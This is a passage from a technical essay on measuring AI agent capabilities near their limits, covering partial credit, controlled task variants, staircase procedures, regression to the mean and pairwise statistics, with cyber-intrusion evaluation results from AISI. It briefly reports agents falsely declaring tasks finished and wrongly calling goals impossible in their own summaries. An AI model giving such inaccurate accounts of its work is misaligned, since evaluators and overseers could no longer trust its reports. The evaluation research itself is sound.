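Picking the first action counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the third as 3.6. To estimate the chance of passing without help, the evaluator adds up the bits and raises 1/2 to that power. If the expert picks the first action at three steps and the third action at another, the total is 6.6 bits, which gives an estimate of 1 in 96.

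The method's weakness is that it counts at least one bit for every step, however easy the step is. A model that always ranks the right action first will get an estimated pass rate of 1 in 1,024 on a ten-step task. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the estimates had little relation to true pass rates. On a debugging task that the agent passed 30% of the time, the method gave 5%. The researchers proposed having the expert record, at each step, what share of the generated actions would make progress. This gave 30% on the debugging task, but only 8% on another task with a true rate of 20%.

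The number of bits may still help compare two versions of an agent on the same task with the same expert. If the old version needed 20 bits of help and the new one needs 5, the new one is probably closer to working alone. But the number of bits understates the help from an expert who plans several steps ahead. Hints written in advance are easier to compare because every agent gets the same ones.

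### Almost-correct results

Some tasks have a natural measure of how close a failed result came. On GSO, which requires 95% of an expert's speed, an agent that reaches 90% fails along with one that changes nothing. Recording the speed shows the difference. (Giving credit for beating the expert is useful at the other end of the scale, on tasks that agents already pass.)

A nearly correct result doesn't always mean that the agent is close to passing. If a program passes 49 of 50 tests, it might fail the last one because of a typo, or because that test is the only one that requires a better algorithm. An evaluator can't tell which from the score.

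### Sudden jumps

Partial scores are central to the dispute over whether capabilities appear suddenly. Researchers had reported that large language models could do some tasks that smaller ones failed completely. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many of these jumps in performance come from how the tasks are scored. If a task has many steps and only a perfect result counts, steady improvement on each step produces near-zero scores for a long time and then a steep rise.

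| Pass rate on each step | 5 independent steps | 32 independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, performance rose gradually with model size instead of jumping. With larger test sets, they found that small models' accuracy had been low but not zero. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules.

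Critics reply that often only the perfect result matters. An agent that completes 95% of the steps in a bank transfer hasn't moved the money. A smooth measure is also easy to find after a jump, but a forecaster has to choose the right one beforehand.

The scoring method explains some sudden jumps in performance, but probably not all. By measuring very low pass rates, Hu and colleagues found steady improvement where ordinary tests showed zero, and they predicted a model's score on programming problems to within 0.05% before training it. But on some tasks, even with this finer measurement, performance rose faster than the usual scaling formula can account for.

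### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

AISI tests agents by having them try to break into simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

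The step counts showed differences between models before any of them had finished, but they gave little indication of how close the first success was. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the increase in the average came from the three successful runs.

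AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer," according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

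It is unclear whether the number of steps completed gave any earlier warning on Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives results for whole solutions, not how far GPT-5.6 Sol got. A network without a planted route has no ready-made list of steps to count, though evaluators could look for milestones that every route must pass. Thesis9 adds that, according to AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, and the tests ran with the models' cyber safeguards off.

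Tests by the security company Irregular show a more gradual improvement between the same two models.

| Test set | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol was already passing some of these related tasks. It performed about the same on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, which suggests that the labels poorly reflected how hard the challenges were for it.

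If we treat each average as the pass rate on one typical task, GPT-6 Astra gained between 0.9 and 2.3 units on the Rasch scale. If GPT-5.6 Sol had ten attempts at Zero Energy, the Rasch model gives only about a 0.3% chance of ten failures followed by eleven passes, even with a gain of 2.3 units and the task difficulty that makes this result most likely. With a discrimination of 3 instead of 1, the chance is about 50%. Zero Energy may therefore discriminate unusually sharply, or GPT-6 Astra may have gained more in the skills this task requires. AISI observed both Astra models testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it hadn't seen before on its simulated networks. This is some evidence for the second explanation. The runs may also not have been independent.

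Both Astra models passed every completed run, but they still differed in time and cost. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### Does partial progress predict later success?

If partial progress gives early warning, then the tasks on which today's agents get furthest should be the first that later agents pass. There is little direct evidence on this, but *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer tasks such as filing expense reports, offers an indirect hint. The weaker agents it tested never finished a task, but they earned more partial credit on the easier of two sets. One got 10.2% of individual fields right on the easier set and 3.1% on the harder one. The strongest agents occasionally finished tasks on the easier set. However, the comparison covers only agents of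 the same period and two groups of tasks.

*EarlyEval* (2026) addresses the different problem of predicting a run's result from its first part so the evaluator can stop the run early. A predictor like this could work by recognizing one agent's habits, such as repeating a failed action, and still be useless for predicting which tasks the next agent will pass.

Evaluators with old records could test whether partial progress predicts later success. They could rank the tasks that every agent failed a year ago by how far those agents got, then check whether newer agents passed the highest-ranked tasks first. To justify the effort of building milestones, this ranking should also predict that order better than human completion time does.

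### Sorting failures by cause

Transcripts, the records of what an agent did and wrote during a run, can show why it stopped making progress. In OS-Marathon, some agents submitted one invoice, saw a confirmation message, and declared the whole expense report finished. Others skipped a final summary that the instructions didn't explicitly mention. A count of completed steps might give these runs the same score as runs in which the agent didn't know how to enter an invoice.

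In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that step counts alone can't show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan. In a follow-up task, an evaluator can start the model at the difficult step to test for the missing skill, or give it a long series of easy steps to test its persistence.

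An agent's own account of a failure can mislead. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studied agents on security tasks that periodically summarized their work and restarted from the summary. When a DeepSeek model declared an intermediate goal impossible in its summary, it reached that goal 10.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% in runs without such a judgment. For a MiMo model, the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%. But in 61 cases across the two models, the agent reached a goal after declaring it impossible. An evaluator who accepted these judgments would have recorded that the agent lacked a skill. The judgments may also be a symptom of runs already going badly, rather than a cause of failure.

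Two people reading the same transcript may disagree about why the agent failed, so evaluators should have two people classify at least some of the transcripts. Raw agreement can overstate how reliable the classifications are, because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two readers sort 100 failures into "missing skill" and "stopped early", agree on 80, and each put 70 under "missing skill". They would agree on about 58 by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 42 on which they also agreed, which here is 22, or 52%. High agreement still doesn't prove that the readers are right, since they may both accept the same misleading explanation from the agent. Changing the suspected cause and running the task again is a stronger test of whether they are.

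### The step that blocks success

The main objection to partial credit is that the score can rise while the agent still fails the step that blocks success. The table compares three versions of an agent on a task with five independent milestones, attempted in order. A run ends at the first milestone the agent fails.

| Version | Pass rate on milestones 1–4 | Pass rate on milestone 5 | Average milestones completed | Overall pass rate |
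|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% each | 1% | 0.9 | 0.06% |
| B | 90% each | 1% | 3.1 | 0.7% |
| C | 50% each | 50% | 1.0 | 3.1% |

C passes the task nearly five times as often as B, although B earns far more partial credit and C earns hardly more than A. B's overall pass rate can't rise above 1% until B gets better at milestone 5.

B reaches the last milestone ten times as often as A does. Defenders of partial credit can count this as real progress, since an agent can't pass a step it never reaches. This is a good reason to record partial progress, but not to reduce it to an average. If the evaluator reports a pass rate for each milestone, counting only the runs that reached it, readers can see the difference between B and C that the table's fourth column hides.

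When agents rarely reach a milestone, the evaluator can start runs from a prepared state. This is particularly useful for the reserve of hard tasks. Suppose an agent has failed two of these tasks four times each. If it then starts from a prepared state and passes the hardest milestone in 3 of 10 runs on the first task but in none on the second, the first task is the better candidate for showing the next improvement.

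## Controlled variants: changing one feature of a task at a time

Starting an agent from a prepared state can show which step of a task it fails, but not why that step is hard. An agent that fails to install a program's software packages may not know the right command, may give up after an error message, or may have overlooked an instruction in a long document. An evaluator can find the cause with controlled variants, which are copies of a task that differ in one feature. If the agent passes when the command works the first time but fails when the first attempt produces an error, the error is stopping it.

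### Features and thresholds

Most features can be set to several levels, and the agent's threshold for a feature is the level at which its pass rate falls to 50%. The evaluator measures each threshold again when a new version of the agent comes out. If the new version can handle more tool failures than the old one but no more reading material, it has probably become better at recovering from errors.

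| Feature | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Two changes to a program | Sixteen changes, each relying on the one before |
| Amount of material | The three relevant files | The same three files among 300 others |
| Missing information | The request includes the order number | The agent has to look the number up |
| Tool failures | The order lookup works | The lookup times out once, then works |
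| Hints | A note names the faulty file | No note |

*How to Arbitrarily Increase the Difficulty of Agent Evaluation Sets*, a blog post from 2026, gives several such pairs. In the easier version of one task, the agent installs packages and runs the tests. In the harder version, the installation needs network permission, and the agent's request is refused with a message that mentions an offline command that would also work. The agent has to accept the refusal, use the offline command and still run the tests. Another pair tests whether the agent stops at the right time. After two different searches find nothing, the agent should report this instead of repeating the second search.

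The post argues that an agent task gets harder when it requires more decisions that depend on earlier results. A long prompt adds little difficulty if the solution is still one obvious tool call. This is a builder's advice, not an experimental finding, so evaluators should check that each change lowers the pass rate. The post also recommends scripting the tools' replies so that the same failure occurs at the same point in every run.

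Evaluators also use variants to detect memorized answers, but for that purpose the change should leave the difficulty the same.

### A repair task at five lengths

Suppose a task is to repair a program through a chain of changes, each depending on the one before. The evaluator creates the task at five lengths, with two versions of each. In one version, the agent gets a written plan listing the changes in order, while in the other it has to work them out. The numbers in the table are invented.

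| Dependent changes | Old agent, no plan | New agent, no plan | Old agent, with plan | New agent, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 4 | 71% | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| 8 | 31% | 66% | 78% | 79% |
| 16 | 6% | 37% | 61% | 60% |
| 32 | 0% | 11% | 38% | 39% |
| **Threshold** | **6 changes** | **12 changes** | **22 changes** | **22 changes** |

The threshold doubles from 6 changes to 12 without a plan but stays at 22 with one. The new agent is no better than the old one at carrying out a given plan, so it must have improved at working out what to do. The average pass rate without a plan rises from 39% to 58%, but that alone would not have shown which ability improved.

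Dividing the pass rate without a plan by the pass rate with one gives a rough estimate of how often the agent finds a correct plan. At 16 changes, this is about 10% for the old agent and 62% for the new one. The estimate assumes that an agent follows its own correct plan as reliably as one it is given.

An improvement in execution, by contrast, would have raised the pass rate mainly on the version with a plan. The old agent's results on that version fit a 3% chance of failing at each change. If the new agent halved that chance and planned no better, the pass rate with a plan would rise from 38% to 62% at 32 changes. Without a plan, the pass rate at eight changes would rise only from 31% to 35%, because poor planning would still cause most of the failures. An evaluator who tested only the version without a plan could easily miss the improvement.

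Showing where an agent improved takes more runs than showing that it improved. At eight changes, the new agent gains 35 percentage points without a plan and 1 point with a plan, a difference of 34 points. With 20 runs per agent and version, the standard error is about 15 points for the gain without a plan and about 20 points for the difference between the two gains. With 50 runs, the standard error of the difference falls to about 12 points, which is small enough to make the difference convincing.

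### The staircase procedure

Measuring a whole table like this is expensive. *Psychophysical measurements in children* estimates that an accurate curve for one listener in a hearing test may take more than 100 trials at each of at least five levels. At that rate, the four columns above would need over 2,000 runs. Hearing researchers often use a staircase procedure instead, which looks for the threshold alone:

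1. Start at an easy level.
2. Raise the difficulty after a pass and lower it after a failure.
3. Note each reversal, which is a level where the direction changes.
4. Stop after a set number of reversals and average their levels.

Suppose the evaluator tests the new agent without a plan, doubling the number of changes after each pass and halving it after each failure. The agent passes at 2, 4 and 8 changes, fails at 16, passes at 8, fails at 16, fails at 8 and passes at 4. The reversals are at 16, 8, 16 and 4, and their geometric mean is about 9.5 changes. This is a fair estimate of the true threshold of 12 for eight runs.

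The procedure settles where moves up and down are equally likely. If *p* is the pass rate, the difficulty rises with probability *p* and falls with probability 1 − *p*, and these are equal at 50%. Suppose the evaluator instead requires two passes in a row before raising the difficulty. A rise then has probability *p*² and a fall has probability 1 − *p*², so the balance is at

*p*² = 1/2, or *p* ≈ 71%

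*PSYCHOACOUSTICS-WEB* (Grassi, Felline and colleagues, 2024) explains that requiring three passes gives a threshold of 79%, and requiring four gives 84%. Harry Levitt described these rules in 1971. Hearing researchers like them because a listener picking the higher of two tones would be right half the time by guessing, which makes a 50% threshold meaningless. Agents can rarely pass a task by guessing, so the simple rule, with its 50% threshold, usually works for them. For a task with a yes-or-no answer, one of the stricter rules is better.

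*Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* describes how unequal steps can make a staircase settle at any pass rate. If the difficulty rises by one step after a pass and falls by three after a failure, the staircase settles at a 75% pass rate. Unequal steps are useful when the evaluator expects a large gain. For example, the best task for detecting a gain of three units on the Rasch scale is one that the old agent passes 18% of the time, and a staircase will settle at that difficulty if each rise is about 4.6 times as large as each fall.

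Steps that are too large make the test jump between very easy and very hard tasks, while small steps make it slow. According to Grassi and colleagues, hearing researchers commonly compromise by changing the level by a factor of 2 for the first four reversals and by about 1.4 for the next eight or twelve, then computing the threshold from only the later reversals.

For a staircase, the evaluator only has to know which of two levels is harder, whereas adaptive testing with an item response model needs a fitted difficulty for every task. Runs within a staircase must happen one after another, as in adaptive testing, but separate staircases, such as those for the old and new agents with and without a plan, can run at the same time.

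### Letting a model tune the settings

A staircase changes one feature, but a task template may have a dozen settings. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for settings that produce a chosen pass rate. This "designer" model reads a description of the template and proposes values. Software then generates a small set of tasks with known answers, the model under test attempts them, and the designer proposes new values based on the pass rate. After ten rounds, the method keeps the settings that came closest to the target.

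They tried this on three kinds of task:

- **Arithmetic:** find a sequence of operations that turns one number into another.
- **Spatial reasoning:** work out where pieces on a square board end up after a series of moves and turns. The board can be 5 to 100 squares wide, with up to 15 of each kind of action.
- **Airline service:** handle a simulated customer's request by using tools to change a database. The settings include the number of actions, passengers and bags. This extends a benchmark called τ-bench.

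Dsouza and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini, with target pass rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 each served as the designer. For comparison, they tried a random search that reused settings close to earlier good ones. They also asked the designers for several proposals without giving them feedback, then picked the best using either short trials or a statistical prediction.

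| Method | Arithmetic | Spatial reasoning | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer with feedback | 8.3–11.8 | 5.0–7.4 | 7.7–13.2 |
| Random search with memory | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| Best proposal, chosen by trial | 11.7–21.4 | 29.8–31.1 | 10.0–20.8 |
| Best proposal, chosen by prediction | 22.2–33.1 | 31.2–33.8 | 9.7–20.2 |

*Average distance from the target pass rate, in percentage points. Ranges cover the three designers.*

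Dsouza and colleagues describe this as a two- to fourfold improvement over the baselines, but the errors were only 1.1 to 1.8 times smaller than those of the best baseline in each case. The researchers repeated each experiment three times, and the uncertainty is large. For example, the airline result for Claude Opus 4.1 was 7.7 points, plus or minus 5.2.

An error of 10 points is small enough for most purposes, because a task with a pass rate of 40% or 60% still gives 96% as much information as one at 50%. A more important limitation is that the method tunes only the average pass rate over a set of tasks, so the evaluator still has to check each task's own pass rate.

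The method also changes many settings at once, so it doesn't show which of them made the tasks hard. An evaluator could use it to find settings where the agent passes about half the time, then change one setting at a time from there. Both steps need software that generates tasks with correct answers, which is much easier to write for board puzzles than for, say, legal research.

People still had to choose which settings the designer could change. When Claude Opus 4.1 proposed its own settings for the airline tasks, including how cooperative the customer is, the method could get within 2 points of the medium and hard targets. On the easier targets, it missed by up to 24 points, compared with about 16 for the settings people chose.

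Some evaluators propose having a strong model write close variations of existing tasks near the agent's capability boundary, instead of filling in a template. They would keep only the variations that software can check and the agent doesn't yet pass reliably. This could supply a steady stream of suitable tasks, but the variations are controlled variants only if the model changes one feature at a time.

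The selection can also create a false impression of progress. Suppose an agent has a true pass rate of 50% on every new task, and the evaluator runs it four times on each and discards the tasks it passes three or four times. In those runs, its pass rate on the remaining tasks will be about 36%. If the agent is run on them again, it will score about 50%, an apparent gain of 14 points. To avoid this, the evaluator should ignore the runs used for selection and test both versions with new runs.

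### Labels and breakdowns

Evaluators can also look for an agent's weaknesses in results they already have. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* does this by labeling each question with the abilities it demands. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the question is. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, which is the same idea as a threshold.

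The labels can explain why a model gets similar scores on different benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on a set of easier olympiad mathematics problems and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions that demand less reasoning but much more knowledge of natural science. The same model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically have a quantitative reasoning demand of 2. The model's ability on that scale was 4.5. The paper predicts that lowering this ability to 3 would barely affect the GSM8K score, while lowering it to 1 would greatly affect the score.

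Labels can cover far more tasks than controlled variants can, and they need no new runs. But questions that demand more of one ability often demand more of others too, so a model may fail them because of those other demands. To limit this, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* estimates each ability only from questions where no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. Even in these questions, the other demands can still rise with the chosen one, up to the same level. A controlled variant avoids this by changing only one demand, though its result may apply only to that task.

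An evaluator can also combine the two methods by labeling the easy and hard versions of a task on all 18 scales to check that only the intended demand changed. The published scales would need some extension for this, because few of the questions behind them resemble agent tasks.

A simpler approach is to split results by type of work, as OpenAI did for its own researchers' coding agents in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18 the agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

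This breakdown shows where the agents are weak, but not why. Model-serving tasks might require more dependent changes, involve less familiar software or have stricter tests than monitoring tasks. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could make one version of a serving task with fewer dependent changes, another with documentation for the unfamiliar software, and a third with more lenient tests. If only the documentation helps, missing knowledge is the likely cause.

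Changes over time in such a breakdown are also hard to interpret. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But according to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents. With controlled variants, the old and new agents attempt the same tasks.

### Interactions between features

The main objection to changing one feature at a time is that it misses interactions between features. Suppose an agent passes 90% of runs on a basic task, 80% on a longer version, and 80% on a version where a tool fails once. If the effects of the two changes added up on the Rasch scale, the agent would pass about 64% of runs with both. But recovering from the failure might use up steps that the longer task needs, so that the agent passes only 30%.

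Testing every combination of five features, each with an easy and a hard level, takes 32 versions of a task. Testing just the basic version, the five single changes and the ten pairs of changes takes 16, but misses problems that arise only when three or more features combine.

The effect of altering a feature also depends on which version of the task is altered. In the invented repair example, a written plan raises the old agent's pass rate by only 5 points when the repair takes two changes, but by 55 points when it takes sixteen. An evaluator who tried the plan only on the short task would conclude that planning hardly matters. It is therefore best to add obstacles to a task the agent usually passes, and hints to one it usually fails.

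### Shortcuts and length

Variants made from one template may share a shortcut. In Dsouza and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, subtraction always takes a number away from itself, which gives zero. A sequence of ten operations that ends in a subtraction looks difficult, but the agent can reach the same answer with a single subtraction. The researchers report that these tasks had several degenerate solutions. Of the four difficulty targets for the arithmetic tasks, they missed the hard one by the most. On the other two kinds of task, they missed the easiest one by the most.

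Agent tasks can have the same flaw. If every tool failure in a set goes away on the second attempt, an agent that always retries will pass all the variants without understanding any of the errors. A new version with this habit will seem much better at recovering from failures. *How to Arbitrarily Increase the Difficulty of Agent Evaluation Sets* suggests checking whether the same sequence of actions solves most tasks of one kind, which is a warning sign. Only renaming files and tests doesn't help, since the sequence stays the same. The post recommends reserving some combinations of features for the final test, such as a retry followed by a refused permission. The set should also include errors where retrying is wrong.

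Longer tasks are not always harder, and when they are, the added difficulty may not be the kind the evaluator wants to measure. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives the example of putting ten simple additions into one question and requiring all ten answers to be right. An agent that gets each addition right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of such questions, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A length threshold found this way measures reliability. Extra length can also add no difficulty. An agent that can write a short program to process one invoice can use the same program to process a hundred.

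Counting the steps in the builder's own solution can therefore give the wrong difficulty. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) addresses this for puzzles that ask for the next items in a sequence. Its generator builds each puzzle from memory lookups and transformations, but the paper calculates difficulty from the simplest rule that a search can find for the sequence. The measure adds two quantities, both in bits: the negative log probability a language model assigns to the rule's description after seeing the sequence, and the logarithm of the number of tokens needed to carry out the rule. A puzzle built in many steps gets a low difficulty if a simple rule produces the same sequence. Across twelve models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success on the puzzles.

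No comparable formula exists for software repair or customer service tasks, but evaluators can apply the same principle by looking for the shortest solution among successful runs. If an agent completes a "16-step" variant in three steps, the evaluator should relabel the variant or remove the shortcut before comparing thresholds.

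## Telling improvement from chance

Choosing tasks that an agent has failed can make it seem to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. An evaluator runs it once on each task, keeps the roughly 50 it failed, and runs the same agent on those again. It will pass about 25, so its score on them rises from 0% to about 50%.

This effect is called regression to the mean. The agent failed the kept tasks partly through bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't repeat. If the agent's pass rates have an average of μ and a variance of τ² across all the tasks, its expected pass rate on the ones it failed once is

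μ − τ²/(1 − μ)

When every task has the same pass rate, τ² is zero and the false gain equals μ. If the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, the second run gives the same results as the first, so there is no false gain.

If an evaluator keeps only the tasks an agent failed in one run, the agent can seem to improve in the next because it may pass some of them by chance. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It passed 42 in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. On the tasks it failed in one run, it would score about 6% in another without any change in ability. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 operations research tasks three times each. It passed 14 in all three runs and another 33 in one or two, so selecting tasks the same way would produce a false gain of about 14 percentage points.

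*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 twice attempted 18 flawed questions, all of which it should have rejected. It caught nine flaws the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven questions. Of the nine flaws it missed the first time, it caught three the second time, which looks like a rise from 0% to 33% on those questions.

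Tests built from tasks near the capability boundary are especially prone to this error. Scoring both the old and the new agent on fresh runs prevents it. In the opening example, the new agent then has to beat 25 passes instead of zero.

Running each task several times before selecting it also helps. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of passing each task in half of a pool and no chance of passing the rest. If the evaluator runs each task once and keeps those the agent fails, the same agent will pass about 12% of them on the next run. If the evaluator runs each task four times and keeps only those the agent fails every time, it will pass about 6%.

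### Tasks chosen because one model failed them

Re-running the old agent doesn't remove every bias from selection. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained a small language model to predict what short programs print, and tested it on 889 programs that it had got wrong in four attempts. On a retest before training, the model got only 12 right, so bad luck explained few of its failures. After one round of training, four separately trained versions got between 92 and 131 right. But on 2,340 new programs, which Schröder had not selected by the model's failures, average accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%. The next two rounds raised that average to 13.8% and then 16.7%.

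The first gain was misleading because two models of equal ability fail on different tasks. A changed model will pass some tasks that the old one failed and fail some that the old one passed, but an exam made of the old model's failures can show only the gains. Schröder also retrained models on the same data with a different random seed. Average accuracy stayed about the same, but in one pair, the first model got 87 programs right that the second got wrong, and the second got 57 right that the first got wrong. An exam made of either model's failures would have made the other look much better.

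Benchmarks that include only tasks current models fail have the same bias. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 expert-level questions and excluded any that the leading models of the time answered correctly. Those models are at a disadvantage compared with models that weren't used to select the questions.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn to measure how much this handicaps the model used as the filter. Filtering with a model never raised that model's rank and usually lowered it by several places. The order of the other models also depended on which model was used as the filter.

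Many benchmarks select tasks using a panel of models instead of one. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why being on the panel still can't help a model. Suppose the builders keep tasks that fewer than half the panel solves. A model's result affects the choice only when the other results leave the task at the threshold, and then the builders keep the task if the model fails and drop it if it passes.

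On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Li found that this lowered each model's score by 4.07 percentage points with a panel of eight, but only 0.39 points with a panel of 96. When Li scored the models on answers to a second prompt format, not used in the filtering, the drop with eight models was 1.24 points. Most of the drop therefore came from scoring the models on the same answers used to choose the tasks, and fresh runs would probably remove that part. The rest reflects more lasting weaknesses.

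The handicap can extend to related models. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and four of the eight belonged to the Llama 2 family. Li had results for five of the eight. On the questions kept from the original test, these five scored an average of 1.68 points lower than models outside the eight with similar overall accuracy. One of the Llama 2 models had the largest penalty, 5.36 points, while a model from another family did slightly better than expected. Li also found 36 pairs of models whose order clearly reversed on the kept questions, and in every pair the model that fell behind was descended from Llama 2. People reviewed the questions after the filtering, so the choice of the eight models may not explain the whole effect.

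Evaluators can avoid biasing the comparison against the old version of an agent by choosing tasks based on human completion time or the results of several unrelated agents. They should also include tasks that the old version often passes, so that the evaluation can detect losses as well as gains.

The old version passes almost none of the tasks in a reserve of hard tasks, so the new version can hardly score lower. If the new version passes a few, that may show only that it is different, not better. Evaluators can check this by running an unrelated agent of about the same ability as the old version. If that agent passes as many reserve tasks as the new version, the passes are weak evidence of improvement.

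### Comparing versions task by task

When two versions attempt the same tasks, the totals leave out useful information. Suppose passes rise from 20 to 26 of 50 tasks, with one run per version on each task. This could happen in very different ways:

| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.33 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the versions were equally good at every task. It comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two versions had different results. If the versions are equally good, each of these tasks is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the chance that six all go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Five gains and no losses would give 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

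A standard test that compares only the totals gives a p-value of about 0.23 in both cases. According to *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which used McNemar's test to compare two language models, pairing makes a test more powerful because it controls for each item's difficulty.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) tested a model on 104 booking tasks before and after fine-tuning, and its average pass rate rose from 53% to 63%. Each average had a standard error of more than 3 points, so comparing the two averages gives a borderline p-value of about 0.05. But the pass rate rose on 62 tasks and fell on only 24. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 1,000 times.

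With several runs per task, evaluators can use a sign-flip test. They subtract the old version's passes from the new version's on each task and add up the differences. They then compare this total with the totals they get by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) used this test to measure four changes to a small coding agent's prompt format. None had a detectable effect, even with 231 tasks and four runs of each version on each task.

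### More tasks or more runs

An agent's average pass rate is uncertain because of luck in the runs and because of the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two:

variance of the average = τ²/*M* + *q*/(*M* × *N*)

Here *M* is the number of tasks, *N* is the number of runs per task, τ² is again the variance of pass rates across tasks, and *q* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single run on a task with pass rate *p*. Adding runs reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both. In one of their simulations, 20 tasks with 20 runs each gave a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too small.

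If tasks were free, the best use of a fixed number of runs would be one run on each of as many tasks as possible. But someone has to build them. If a task costs as much to build as *c* runs, a budget of *B* runs pays for *B*/(*c* + *N*) tasks, and the variance becomes

(τ² + *q*/*N*) × (*c* + *N*)/*B*

This is smallest when *N* = √(*c* × *q*/τ²). If building a task costs as much as 20 runs, the best number of runs per task is about one with the variation GPT-6 Astra showed on its 50 computer tasks, and four or five with the variation DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed on the operations research tasks.

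These formulas apply when the evaluator wants to generalize to other tasks of the same kind. If only the existing tasks matter, the first term disappears and the evaluator can make the result as precise as they like by adding runs.

When two versions attempt the same tasks, differences in task difficulty cancel out. The variance of the gain across tasks then replaces τ², and the sum of the two versions' *q* values replaces *q*. Near the capability boundary, *q* is large, so repeated runs help more than they do when measuring a general score. The table assumes that *q* is 0.2 for each version and that the true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points.

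| Tasks | Runs per task and version | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 9.2 points |
| 50 | 4 | 4.9 points |
| 200 | 1 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 16 | 3.1 points |
| 800 | 1 | 2.3 points |
| 50 | unlimited | 2.1 points |

Running 50 tasks four times is almost as good as building another 150. After that, new tasks help considerably more.

### When repeated runs agree

On many tasks, repeated runs add little because they nearly always give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of model-task pairs in METR's data had the same result in every run. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and each model's fitted curve gave the right pass rate for every task of a given length.

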